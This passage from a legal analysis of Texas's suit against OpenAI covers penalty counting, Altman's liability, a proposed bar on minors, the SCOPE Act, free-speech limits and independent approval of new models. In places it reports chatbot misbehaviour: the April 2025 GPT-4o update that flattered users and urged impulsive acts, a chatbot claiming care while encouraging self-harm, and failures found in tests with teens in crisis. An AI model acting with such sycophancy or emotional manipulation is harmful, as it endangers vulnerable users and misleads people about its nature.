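| Conversation in which the protections failed | 5,000 | $50 million | $500,000 |
| Minor's account | 500,000 | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Texas user | 7 million | $70 billion | $700 million |

OpenAI would want to count each advertisement as one violation. That stays close to the statute, since the advertisement is the deceptive act, but it treats a notice that ten people saw the same as a national campaign. Few jurors would think a $30,000 penalty is enough to deter OpenAI.

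Texas would argue that OpenAI deceived each user separately. A consumer who sues over deception must have relied on it, but section 17.47 contains no such requirement for the state, so Texas would not need testimony from seven million users. It would still have trouble showing that OpenAI deceived each of them, because many adults use ChatGPT without having seen an advertisement about teenagers.

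Minors' accounts fit both the claim and the SCOPE Act count better. But Texas complains that OpenAI does not verify ages, so nobody knows exactly how many of these accounts exist, and the jury would have to choose between estimates.

Counting violations by conversation fits a different theory, that the chatbot itself deceived someone, for example by claiming to care about a user while encouraging self-harm. This ties the penalty to conduct that endangered someone. But if every conversation on a product falsely sold as safe were a violation, and each of the seven million users had just one conversation a week, the maximum would be $3.64 trillion a year.

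Texas might also try to add these counts together. A sixteen-year-old who saw one advertisement, opened an account and had two bad conversations would then represent four violations. OpenAI would argue that this punishes it several times for one false claim, and a judge might well agree.

### How juries have counted

At least one Texas jury has found thousands of violations. In 2012, jurors decided that TaxMasters, a firm that sold help with tax debts, and its chief executive, Patrick Cox, had deceived customers. According to Hancock (2014), in *Patrick R. Cox v. State*, the judgment against Cox rested on 15,625 violations and included $31.25 million in penalties, or $2,000 per violation, a tenth of the maximum at the time. TaxMasters advertised on national television, but judging by the number of violations, the jury seems to have counted customers rather than commercials. An appeals court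 later threw out the award for reasons unrelated to how violations were counted, so the case is better evidence of what a jury might do than of what an appeals court would accept.

New Mexico's consumer law also sets penalties per violation, up to $5,000, and Meta lost two cases under it in 2026, one of them about child safety. In that case, the state asked for $5,000 per teenager for each type of violation, about $2 billion in all, Quartz reported. The state said Meta had 208,000 teenage users a month in New Mexico, a figure it said came from the company. In March the jury found 37,500 violations of each of two provisions, in effect two for each teenager it thought was affected, and the penalties came to $375 million. A juror said the panel had compromised on how many teenagers were affected and then chosen the maximum penalty for each violation, according to WTOP (2026).

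The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) reports that the judge awarded the other $567 million of the $942 million for young people's mental health, after finding that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. Texas has brought no public nuisance claim against OpenAI, so it cannot obtain a similar award on that basis.

Meta's other loss concerned Facebook's public statements about privacy and content moderation. The case arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data from about 87 million profiles. New Mexico argued that these statements had deceived everyone in the state, including people who did not use Facebook. The jury agreed in September and found 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's population, on certain counts, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*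 (2026). The total was about 43.9 million, which reflects statements and their expected audiences rather than distinct residents, according to The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026).

The maximum penalty against Meta was $219.5 billion. On 21 October, two days before Texas sued OpenAI, Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). The state in that case had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had asked for a limit of $3.45 billion.

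If a Texas jury counted the same way, the one false claim in the example would produce about 31 million violations, one for each Texan, and a maximum penalty of $310 billion. The weakness in this method, as Meta's lawyer pointed out, is that the jury did not find that any New Mexican had seen or heard the statements. Meta is expected to appeal, and experts think it has a good case for a reduction (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). The March jury's method looks more likely to survive an appeal because it at least started with the people affected.

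### When a penalty becomes an excessive fine

The Texas and United States constitutions both forbid excessive fines. In *The State of Texas v. Bernard Morello* (2018), the Texas Supreme Court treated civil penalties as fines under the state constitution, but said it would override the Legislature's choice only in extraordinary cases, where a fine would "shock the sense of mankind". Morello owed $367,250 for failing for years to comply with a groundwater clean-up plan. Because this penalty was set at the statutory minimum of $50 a day, the court did not need to decide how high a penalty could go.

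Under the federal test from *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. The US Supreme Court has not settled whether the protection against excessive fines covers corporations, but a company can also object that an extreme penalty denies it due process. The Court rejected that objection in *Waters-Pierce Oil Co. v. Texas* (1909), upholding $1,623,900 in penalties that Texas had won from an oil company for antitrust violations, calculated by the day. It noted that the company had over $40 million in assets and had paid dividends as high as 700%.

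No ruling sets the amount at which a penalty becomes unconstitutional. In the example, penalties of $30,000 or $50 million would be constitutional for a company of OpenAI's size. A $5 billion penalty is arguable, and would depend on what the jury found about harm to minors and what OpenAI knew. A $70 billion penalty would be unlikely to survive, because most of those users may never have seen the claim. At the New Mexico rate of $570 per violation, seven million violations would bring a penalty of about $4 billion, so a court could accept a very broad count and still avoid much of the constitutional problem by setting a lower penalty per violation.

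### Disgorgement and restitution

Restitution returns money to the people who paid it, whereas disgorged gains need not go to the victims.

Section 17.47 clearly authorises restitution. A court may make orders to compensate "identifiable persons" for actual damages, or to "restore money or property" that the defendant acquired unlawfully. The section does not mention disgorgement. Restoring something usually means returning it to whoever had it before, and paying OpenAI's profits into the state treasury would not do that.

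Texas could argue that judges have long had the power to strip wrongdoers of their profits without a statute. Texas courts do this to people who betray a position of trust, such as a trustee or a business partner, but a company that sells a chatbot does not normally owe its users a duty of loyalty. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a federal provision that mentioned only injunctions did not let courts award money. The DTPA does mention restoring money, but a Texas judge who took the same approach would probably allow only restitution. Texas has also sought the return of revenue in other suits, including one against the chat platform Discord that Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* describes, but these repeated requests do not show that the statute allows it.

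The distinction matters a great deal because many people use the product for free. Suppose 100,000 Texans each paid $20 a month for a year because of OpenAI's false claim. Restitution would be $24 million, and users of the free version would get nothing because they paid nothing. An order to restore money also could not cover the rise in OpenAI's valuation, which Texas attributes to deceit, because the company did not take that value from Texans.

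Section 17.47 also bars damages for losses from more than two years before the state sued, which here means before 23 October 2024. A court can appoint a receiver or sequester assets only if a defendant has failed to pay court-ordered restitution within three months after the order became final and could no longer be appealed. The statute therefore gives Texas no way to take OpenAI's assets at the start of the case, even if it wants them, as one report of the petition suggests.

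### Whether Altman could have to pay

People who work for a company are liable under the DTPA for their own deceptions, so Altman cannot avoid the claim just because he was acting for OpenAI. In *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court held that homeowners could sue a homebuilder's sales agent for misstating the size of their lots, even though he was acting for the builder, because the statute allows claims against "any person". According to Jackson Walker's *Texas Supreme Court Reaffirms Personal Liability for Corporate Officers and Directors*, the court has since confirmed that a law limiting shareholders' liability for a company's contracts does not shield officers from liability for their own fraud.

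Running the company does not by itself make Altman liable either, as Cox's appeal shows. Cox owned most of TaxMasters, ran it and appeared in its commercials, and the appeals court thought it apparent that he knew about many of its deceptive practices. The state argued that he was liable as the company's "guiding spirit", a theory that federal courts accept in Federal Trade Commission cases, but the court refused to apply it. It required evidence that Cox had deceived customers himself or directed others to do so, and held that failing to stop them was not enough. It found no evidence that he had written the sales script or told staff to use it.

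Cox's statements in the commercials weren't enough for the state to win either. He had said that the firm settled tax debts for "pennies on the dollar", and the state showed that he had no proof of this but didn't show that it was false. The appeals court cancelled everything he owed, which was more than $46 million including restitution and attorneys' fees.

The Fifteenth Court of Appeals would not have to follow that decision, because it came from another appeals court. Texas could cite *Morello*, a later Texas Supreme Court ruling that held a company's owner personally liable. But the water pollution statute in that case applied to anyone who would "cause, suffer, allow, or permit" a violation. The DTPA has no such wording, which matters because a chief executive allows much more than he personally says or directs.

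Texas therefore needs evidence that Altman made false statements himself or directed OpenAI's. The quotation that opens the petition does little to show either. Bot Mutiny reports that it dates from 2015, when Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He said this seven years before ChatGPT came out, and it is nearly the opposite of a safety assurance. It might help show that he knew of dangers, but a promise that ChatGPT was safe for children, made after he had seen test results showing otherwise, would be far more useful.

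The Florida Attorney General relies more on participation, alleging that Altman "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment of ChatGPT". That allegation alone would probably not be enough in Texas, because the DTPA forbids deception, not bad design. It would be stronger if the design itself was deceptive. For example, if Altman had told engineers to make the chatbot claim human feelings, he would have directed the conduct Texas complains about.

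Altman lives in California and may also argue that a Texas court has no jurisdiction over him. OpenAI would be unlikely to win that argument because it sells subscriptions to Texans, but Altman has a better chance. A Texas court can hear a claim against a nonresident only if he purposefully directed conduct at the state and the claim arises from or relates to that conduct. A trip to Texas to visit a data centre would not meet this test because the suit is not about data centres.

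Texas courts have taken jurisdiction over officers whom plaintiffs accused of personal wrongdoing, including one who had falsified securities filings. But in *Rittenmeyer v. Grauer* (2003), the Dallas appeals court held that the power to veto a board's decision was not enough for jurisdiction. Altman's San Francisco interview, which people watched in Texas and elsewhere, falls somewhere between these cases. Texas would cite *State v. Volkswagen* (2023), in which the Texas Supreme Court let the state sue the carmaker's German parent over software that reached cars in Texas as part of a nationwide programme. However, an interview is a weaker connection to Texas than software that altered particular cars there. Altman must raise any objection to jurisdiction before he files anything else, and the losing side can appeal the ruling immediately.

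An injunction against OpenAI would already bind Altman as an officer, so suing him mainly gives Texas a second source of penalties. In *Morello*, the state had already won $325,600 from the company when it sought $367,250 from the owner. The court did not consider this double recovery, because penalties punish people rather than reimburse the state. Suing Altman also gives Texas some leverage in settlement talks, since few chief executives want to testify about their own statements with their own money at stake.

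### What Texas got from Meta and Google

Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle a suit over Facebook's use of facial recognition on people's photographs. *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy* (2025) explains that Texas relied on its biometric privacy law, which allows up to $25,000 per violation. The payment equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations, in a state of about 31 million people. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims about location tracking, its private browsing mode and biometric data.

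Neither company admitted wrongdoing or had to change much. Meta had announced the end of its facial recognition system in 2021, before Texas sued. Its settlement reportedly set up a procedure for notifying the attorney general about new activities that might fall under the biometric law. Google said its settlement required no new product changes because it had already changed the policies in question.

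Texas is asking much more of OpenAI, which would have to withdraw a product that minors use now and hold back unreleased models. Money would probably be the easier part to agree on. A payment the size of Meta's would be about 0.1% of the valuation in the petition. Fortune (2026) reported that investors seemed unconcerned by Meta's $942 million loss in New Mexico. Meta had made about $60 billion in profit the year before. OpenAI might reasonably pay much more than $1.4 billion to keep control over when it releases its models.

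## Barring minors from ChatGPT

The order Texas seeks on minors would require OpenAI to bar everyone under 18 in the state from ChatGPT, apparently including those whose parents approve. A penalty of any size would still let the company run ChatGPT as it does now.

### What the bar would cover

News reports describe the request differently. Bot Mutiny writes that Texas wants to stop the defendants from offering ChatGPT to minors, while Klibanoff writes that OpenAI would have to block minors' access. If the order only barred offering ChatGPT to minors, OpenAI could argue that it complied by changing its terms, closing accounts it knew belonged to children and checking ages at sign-up. Under an order to block access, the company would be in breach whenever a child got through, which no age check fully prevents.

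A judge who wanted to protect minors could choose a measure weaker than a ban. Under a parental consent rule, minors could use ChatGPT if a parent agreed, much as federal privacy law requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13. A teen version would admit all minors but give them stricter safeguards. An age check for certain features, such as sexual conversations, would leave ordinary use open to everyone. Texas asked for less than a ban in a similar case against Snapchat. It wanted the company to change how it markets and rates its app, disclose features the state calls addictive and strengthen its tools for parents, according to Fox 4's *Texas sues Snapchat alleging addictive design and child safety violations*.

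Four hard cases show how far the bar differs from two of the alternatives.

| User in Texas | Bar on minors | Parental consent rule | Teen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 17-year-old whose parent agrees | Loses ChatGPT | Keeps it | Keeps it, with tighter guardrails |
| A 17-year-old with a university account | Loses it unless the order exempts schools | Keeps it if a parent agrees | Keeps it, with tighter guardrails |
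| Someone who is not logged in | Must prove their age or lose access | Must prove their age or show consent | Gets the teen version unless OpenAI can tell they are an adult |
| A 15-year-old using another company's app built on OpenAI's models | Probably unaffected | Probably unaffected | Probably unaffected |

OpenAI's terms already require users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission, though Texas complains that nobody checks. A bar on minors would override the decision of a parent who lets a 17-year-old use ChatGPT. That parent could presumably still type the teenager's questions into their own account, since OpenAI would then be offering ChatGPT to an adult.

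A ban on minors would be awkward to apply to university accounts, because OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT to universities and some first-year students are 17. An injunction would bind OpenAI, not the universities, so OpenAI would have to make them exclude those students or ask the judge for an exemption. There is a good case for an exemption, because a university knows its students' ages and can supervise how they use the product, which is much of what Texas says is missing elsewhere.

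People can also use ChatGPT without an account, in which case OpenAI has no birth date, earlier conversations or linked parent to help establish their age. To comply with the bar, OpenAI would have to require proof of age from each of these visitors or end use without an account in Texas. Either way, adults there could no longer use ChatGPT without identifying themselves.

The reported request names ChatGPT, not OpenAI's models, which other companies pay to build into their own products. A 15-year-old barred from ChatGPT could therefore keep talking to the same model through a homework or companion app that lacks ChatGPT's protections for teenagers. Texas could ask for a wider order, but OpenAI would then have to find out the ages of other companies' customers.

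### What OpenAI already does

In January 2026 OpenAI began to introduce age prediction, software that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as the age the user gave, how long the account has existed and when the person uses it. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors can prove their age, for example with a selfie.

Users whom OpenAI identifies as minors get ChatGPT for Teens, which the company announced on 18 August 2026. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, explains that it is a mode within the ordinary product rather than a separate app, and that it starts automatically when OpenAI knows or suspects that the user is a teenager. In this mode, the chatbot is supposed to avoid using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. The mode also includes a reminder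 meant to discourage pupils from copying homework answers.

Parental controls work only if a parent creates an account and links it to the child's. Teenagers without a linked parent still get the teen mode, but nobody receives alerts about them and they must set their own limits on hours of use, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Torney and Radesky, who wrote for the same organisation, doubt that the controls help most families, because many parents do not understand them or never turn them on.

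Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after the new mode launched to compare the two. Its testers pose as young users and ask the kinds of questions children ask, in both single prompts and longer exchanges. They used more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT in two rounds. The first ran from 13 July to 17 August on paid accounts, some registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others to 17-year-olds without one. The second began on 25 August, a week after the launch.

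Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed, and some got worse after the launch. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that the product failed on three of the five severe harms that Common Sense Media treats as red lines, and that it kept using language that invited teenagers to stay in the chat even when they described a crisis.

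The finding about alerts is the most useful to Texas. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert reached the parents. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because if alerts worked half the time, independently for each account, the chance of 13 accounts producing none would be about one in 8,000. OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. That may be right if, for example, the alerts depend on a longer history than a new account has. But then a parent who had just linked a child's account might not be alerted either.

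The drop in the rating is weaker evidence than it looks. Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall in October 2025, but a month later it rated ChatGPT's mental health support "Unacceptable Risk". The 2026 assessment merged the two sets of tests, which may explain part of the drop. The tests also did not measure whether real children came to harm, or how often a typical teenager would encounter these failures. Still, it is hard to dismiss the testers as hostile to the industry, because Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which runs the assessments, takes money from industry as well as philanthropy. In January 2026, Common Sense Media also announced that it would work with OpenAI on a youth safety measure.

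Common Sense Media called on OpenAI to stop marketing the teen mode and keep teenagers off ChatGPT "until it can offer a safe, developmentally appropriate experience". Texas wants a similar exclusion, but press accounts of its request don't mention that OpenAI could end it by fixing the product. Teenagers who left ChatGPT might not find a safer alternative. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) found that Claude, Gemini and Meta AI also failed to recognise and respond properly to mental health conditions common in young people.

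### How many people an age check gets wrong

There seem to be no published figures on how often OpenAI's age prediction is wrong. When the teen mode came out, Torney and Radesky said they wanted to know this, particularly for teenagers who log out or give a false age.

Suppose ChatGPT has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, and the software detects 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of the adults for minors. It would block 90,000 minors and miss 10,000, and it would also block 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. Adults would make up a third of the blocked users, despite the 5% error rate, because they outnumber minors nine to one.

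OpenAI could set the software to flag more or fewer users as minors, but reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The other two rows below are also invented.

| Minors detected | Adults misjudged | Minors who get through | Adults blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| 99% | 20% | 1,000 | 180,000 |

A bar would make these errors much more serious. At present, an adult whom the software misclassifies as a teenager gets a more cautious chatbot. This is a nuisance, but mild enough that OpenAI can treat doubtful cases as minors. Under the Texas order, the same adult would lose ChatGPT altogether until they proved their age. If four in five of the 45,000 did so, 9,000 adults would still be locked out, some because they had no suitable document or did not want to give one to OpenAI.

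The errors would also cluster around the age limit. Software that looks at behaviour may distinguish a 12-year-old from a 40-year-old quite well, but a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old behave much alike. Many of the 10,000 minors who got through would probably be 16 or 17, and many of the blocked adults would be students. That is tolerable if Texas mainly worries about young children, but the teenagers in the best-known cases against chatbot companies were mostly much older.

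Checking everyone's identity document would reduce the guesswork, but all 900,000 adults would have to go through the check to find 100,000 minors, and some of those minors would borrow a parent's card. An order that only required OpenAI to keep minors out would let the company choose between the rows of the table. Because OpenAI would risk contempt for the minors it missed but not for the adults it wrongly blocked, it would have a strong incentive to choose the last row.

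### What the SCOPE Act requires

Most of Texas's SCOPE Act took effect in September 2024. Except for one provision on sexual material, the Act as passed covers a company only if its service lets users interact socially with each other, create a public or semi-public profile, and post content that other users can see, such as in a chat room or a feed.

A covered company must ask people's age before they create an account and treat anyone who registers with an age under 18 as a "known minor". A child also counts as a known minor if a parent tells the company the child's age or successfully disputes the age on the account. Unless a verified parent decides otherwise, the company may not sell or share a known minor's personal information, track their precise location, show them targeted advertising or let them buy things. It must have a strategy to keep known minors from material that promotes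 suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, drug abuse and several other harms. It must also check that a supposed parent is the parent, and give that parent tools to control the account's settings and limit the child's time on it.

Texas alleges that OpenAI lets anyone link an account as a "parent" without checking who they are, which would fairly plainly breach these duties if the Act covers OpenAI. The complaint that OpenAI takes users' word for their age is weaker, because the Act generally requires a company to register ages, not verify them. An early House version of the Texas Legislature's *Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act* also protected minors whose age a company "wilfully disregards", but the enacted definition uses only the word "knows".

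If OpenAI's age-prediction software concludes that a user who registered as 19 is probably 14, Texas could argue that OpenAI knows the user is a minor. OpenAI would answer that an estimate is not knowledge. A ruling for Texas would give companies a reason not to estimate ages at all, which is not what the state wants.

Texas would not have to prove that OpenAI said anything false, because a violation of the Act counts as a deceptive practice under the DTPA. Only the attorney general's consumer protection division can bring such a case. The parent of an affected minor can sue for an injunction or a declaration of their rights, but not for damages.

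### Whether the Act covers ChatGPT at all

OpenAI's best defence to this count is that the Act does not regulate services like ChatGPT. A teenager asking a chatbot about algebra is not interacting with another user, and no other user sees the conversation. Hetzscholdt's chatbot-written analysis of the petition describes this as a serious obstacle for Texas, and the text of the Act supports that assessment.

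Texas can reply that ChatGPT is no longer only a private conversation. In November 2025 OpenAI introduced group chats, in which up to 20 people can talk to each other and to ChatGPT under names and pictures they choose. That arguably gives the service all three features. Most people use ChatGPT alone, but that does not seem to matter. A Texas Senate committee's draft would have covered only services with "a primary function" of connecting users, but the enacted Act dropped those words, so OpenAI would have difficulty asking a judge to read them back in.

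Texas has already used the Act to investigate a chatbot service. In December 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced investigations under the Act and a state privacy law into Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, and fourteen other companies. But opening an investigation only shows how the attorney general's office reads the law. Character.AI is also closer to a social network than ChatGPT is, because many of its users make characters for others to use.

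Texas may be able to satisfy the three-part test by pointing to group chats, but the Act also has an exemption that fits ChatGPT well. It excludes a service that primarily gives users access to content "primarily generated or selected" by the provider, if features such as chat and comments are incidental. OpenAI's model generates nearly everything a ChatGPT user reads, and group chats look incidental to that, though the Legislature was probably thinking of news sites with comment sections. Texas might argue that users produce the content jointly through their prompts, or that chatting is the main purpose of a chatbot. The second argument relies on a different sense of "chat", which in this provision most naturally means chat between people.

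On this reading, Texas will probably struggle to win the SCOPE Act count. If the state won because of group chats, OpenAI could switch them off in Texas and argue that the Act no longer applied.

### The federal challenges to the Act

Two groups challenged the Act in federal court in Austin in the summer of 2024. One consisted of the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice, trade associations whose members include Google and Meta. The other consisted of a student organisation, a 16-year-old, an advertising agency and a man who posts about living with bipolar disorder. According to Judge Douglas (2026) in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, the trial judge blocked the duty to filter harmful content in August 2024, and in February 2025 he also blocked the rules on advertising to minors and the requirement that sites with large amounts of sexual material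 check ages.

He left the rest of the Act in force, including the duties to register ages, verify parents and give them tools. Texas relies mainly on those duties in its case against OpenAI, as far as press accounts show. Crowell & Moring report that Texas had also sued TikTok under the Act in October 2024, over duties that were not in dispute in the federal cases.

In July 2026, Douglas and two colleagues on the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, partly upheld these rulings. They held that the filtering duty was overridden by Section 230, the federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. They also held that the students and their fellow plaintiffs could not challenge three of the rules, because it was too speculative whether social media companies would respond by suppressing anything the plaintiffs wanted to say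 or read. The rule on sexual material could stand, because the US Supreme Court had since approved a very similar one.

Texas asked all the Fifth Circuit's active judges to reconsider. MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026) reports that the state argued the Act regulates the companies' "own speech and expressive products", not what their users post. On 28 October, five days after Texas sued OpenAI, the Fifth Circuit (2026) agreed to rehear the cases and cancelled the July opinion. It has not set a date for argument. The trial judge's injunctions presumably remain in force until the full court rules.

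OpenAI has less to gain from the Section 230 argument than Meta does, because ChatGPT composes its own replies, while Meta can say that someone else wrote the harmful post. Texas's argument about companies' own speech therefore fits a chatbot better than a social network. But by calling such products expressive in one court, Texas will make it harder to argue in another that banning minors from ChatGPT has nothing to do with free speech.

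### Whether a law on minors' access can support ending it

Even if the Act covers ChatGPT, it is written throughout on the assumption that minors will use covered services. It sets out what a company must do when it "enters into an agreement with a known minor" and what a parent may change about the child's account. These provisions would make no sense if the usual remedy for a breach were to bar children from having accounts.

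The Act bars minors outright in one case. If more than a third of the material a company knowingly publishes is obscene or sexually harmful to minors, the company must verify that its users are adults and deny access to anyone under 18. This provision applies to all digital services, including those without social features, but ChatGPT's share of such material is far below a third. The provision hurts Texas's case more than it helps, because it shows that the Legislature knew how to exclude minors and did so only for a narrow kind of service.

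In spring 2023 the Legislature also considered a version of the bill that would have prohibited companies from making agreements with known minors without a parent's verifiable consent, according to *House Bill 18* (2023), a supportive analysis by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank. The enacted Act has no such general rule. A judge who barred all minors from ChatGPT, whatever their parents wanted, would go further than a proposal that legislators had dropped.

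Texas's best answer is that the DTPA, under which it seeks the order, lets a court "prevent" violations. If OpenAI cannot verify parents or give them the required tools, then every minor's account involves a continuing breach, and suspending those accounts is the only sure way to stop it. This is a decent argument for a temporary suspension. A judge could forbid OpenAI to keep known minors' accounts in Texas until it had a working system for verifying parents, and that order would fit the violation. The argument would not justify a permanent bar, because OpenAI would have to turn minors away even if it complied with every duty in the Act.

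The deception count does not easily justify barring minors, because OpenAI could correct a false claim about parental alerts without closing any accounts. Common Sense Media's recommendation would help Texas argue that accurate claims are not enough, but it concerns the product as tested in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI will very likely have changed the product by the time of a trial.

### Minors' right to receive speech

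OpenAI would also have an argument under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. It has four steps:

1. The First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers, or at least people's right to receive them.
2. Minors have that right too, on most subjects.
3. A court must therefore apply a demanding test to an order that cuts minors off from all of these answers.
4. The bar fails the test, because weaker measures could protect minors while restricting less speech.

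Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all is unsettled. The rest of the argument fails if it is not, and the question matters even more for the approval requirement.

The main authority on minors' rights is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors, holding that a state's power to protect children does not include a general power to decide which ideas they may encounter. California's law let parents buy the games for their children, but Texas's request, according to press accounts, would bar OpenAI from giving a 17-year-old an account even if both parents asked for one.

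Texas would reply that a video game is a finished work, whereas ChatGPT answers the child personally, may remember what the child said last week and can behave like a friend. It would argue that it is regulating how a product behaves towards children, not the ideas the product conveys. This argument is strong for a chatbot that tells a lonely 14-year-old that it loves them, but the bar would also cover an explanation of photosynthesis, where the argument has almost no force.

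How strictly a court would review the bar depends on why Texas wants it. When a government restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the restriction to be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. If the reason is unrelated to content, they apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the restriction must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. To argue for intermediate scrutiny, Texas would point out that its bar applies to everything ChatGPT says. It could cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court used that test to uphold a law that would close TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. But Congress's main concern there was the data TikTok collected. Several of Texas's complaints are about what ChatGPT tells people, such as how to harm themselves,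 which looks like an objection to content.

The ban might fail either test. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court assumed that intermediate scrutiny applied and still struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, because it barred them from so much lawful speech. Those offenders were adults, and a state has more power over children, but a complete ban is still hard to defend when the state could ask for working parental alerts, time limits or verified consent.

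Texas's strongest evidence on this point is that OpenAI has already tried a weaker measure, alerts, which failed according to Common Sense Media. That is stronger evidence than California had in *Brown*, where studies did not show that violent games caused children to act aggressively. But the failure justifies ordering OpenAI to make its alerts work before it justifies barring every teenager. The Supreme Court also faulted California for restricting video games but not other violent entertainment, and OpenAI could similarly object to an order that applies to only one company.

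### What age checks do to adults

The bar would also burden adults, who would have to prove their age or let OpenAI estimate it before reading lawful answers. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because it found that the law burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally.

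That decision helps Texas less than its outcome suggests. The state could require the age check because minors have no right to that sexual material. They do have a right to most of what ChatGPT produces, so an age check for the whole service would enforce a restriction that the state may have no power to impose. The decision would much more easily support an age check for sexual conversations alone, which would leave homework help and recipes open to everyone.

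Rulings on another Texas law suggest that courts may tolerate broader age checks. The App Store Accountability Act requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) blocked it shortly before it was to take effect, noting that it restricts access to a vast range of speech. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit suspended that ruling and said Texas would probably win its appeal, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand* reports that the Supreme Court then let the state enforce the law while the case continues.

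Neither decision finally settles whether the app store law is constitutional, and a Texas state court does not have to follow the Fifth Circuit. But the decisions do make it harder for OpenAI to argue that any age check on general-purpose software is plainly unlawful. OpenAI could also use the law in its own defense. Although the law does not cover the ChatGPT website, it already requires a parent's consent before a Texas teenager downloads the app, and it allows the download once the parent agrees. Texas would have to explain why a judge should bar the same teenager even with a parent's consent.

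## What independent approval of new models would involve

Under the approval requirement, an independent evaluator would decide which new models reached adults, who could keep using ChatGPT even if Texas won its bar on minors. The request, as Bot Mutiny reports it, does not define "new model", "independent" or "approval", and it sets no deadline, standard or right of appeal. A judge would have to settle these points, assuming a court can order such a review.

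### What counts as a new model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI later admitted that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it about three days after its release. Texas complains of similar harm, but it is unclear whether the update would count as a new model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, all under the same name.

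If a model counts as new only when it has a new name, OpenAI could have released the flattering update in Texas without approval. A stricter definition would cover any change to a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. Under that definition, the update would have needed approval, but so would many trivial ones.

OpenAI can also change how ChatGPT behaves without changing the model's weights, by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. OpenAI first responded to the flattery by editing GPT-4o's system prompt, and restoring the old version of the model took about another day. Requiring approval for prompt changes would have delayed that first fix for Texans, but without such a requirement OpenAI could rewrite a model's instructions after getting it approved.

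A router, which chooses the model that answers, raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes moving sensitive conversations to safer models. This involves no new model, but it changes the answer a person in distress gets, and a faulty router could send them to a worse model.

New products can also run on existing models. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added "dots", agents that work continuously, to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model that dots run on, which was released earlier that month. An agent that is always on could do things that a chatbot that only responds to questions could not, but approval of the model would already have covered it.

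| Change | New name? | New weights? | Substantially different behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update of April 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edited system prompt | No | No | Sometimes |
| Router that switches models | No | No | For some users |
| Always-on agent using an existing model | New product name only | No | Probably |

A definition based on behaviour fits Texas's purpose best, but OpenAI would have to test an update to find out whether it needed testing. OpenAI would probably have misjudged the April 2025 update, because its pre-release checks did not test for flattery.

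"Release" also needs a definition. OpenAI had tried the GPT-4o update on a small share of users, who liked it. If some of them were in Texas, that trial was arguably a release, and under the order OpenAI would have to leave Texans out of such trials. Another problem is that companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. A developer in Austin is plainly a Texas user, but a firm in Ohio is not, even though its app may pass the model's answers to Texans.

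Approval would be hardest to apply to downloadable models. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, which anyone can copy and run. OpenAI could block downloads from Texas, but Texans could get the files from someone else. Users can also retrain the models to remove their guardrails, so an evaluator would need to consider what the models would do without them.

### The evaluator and the guardrails

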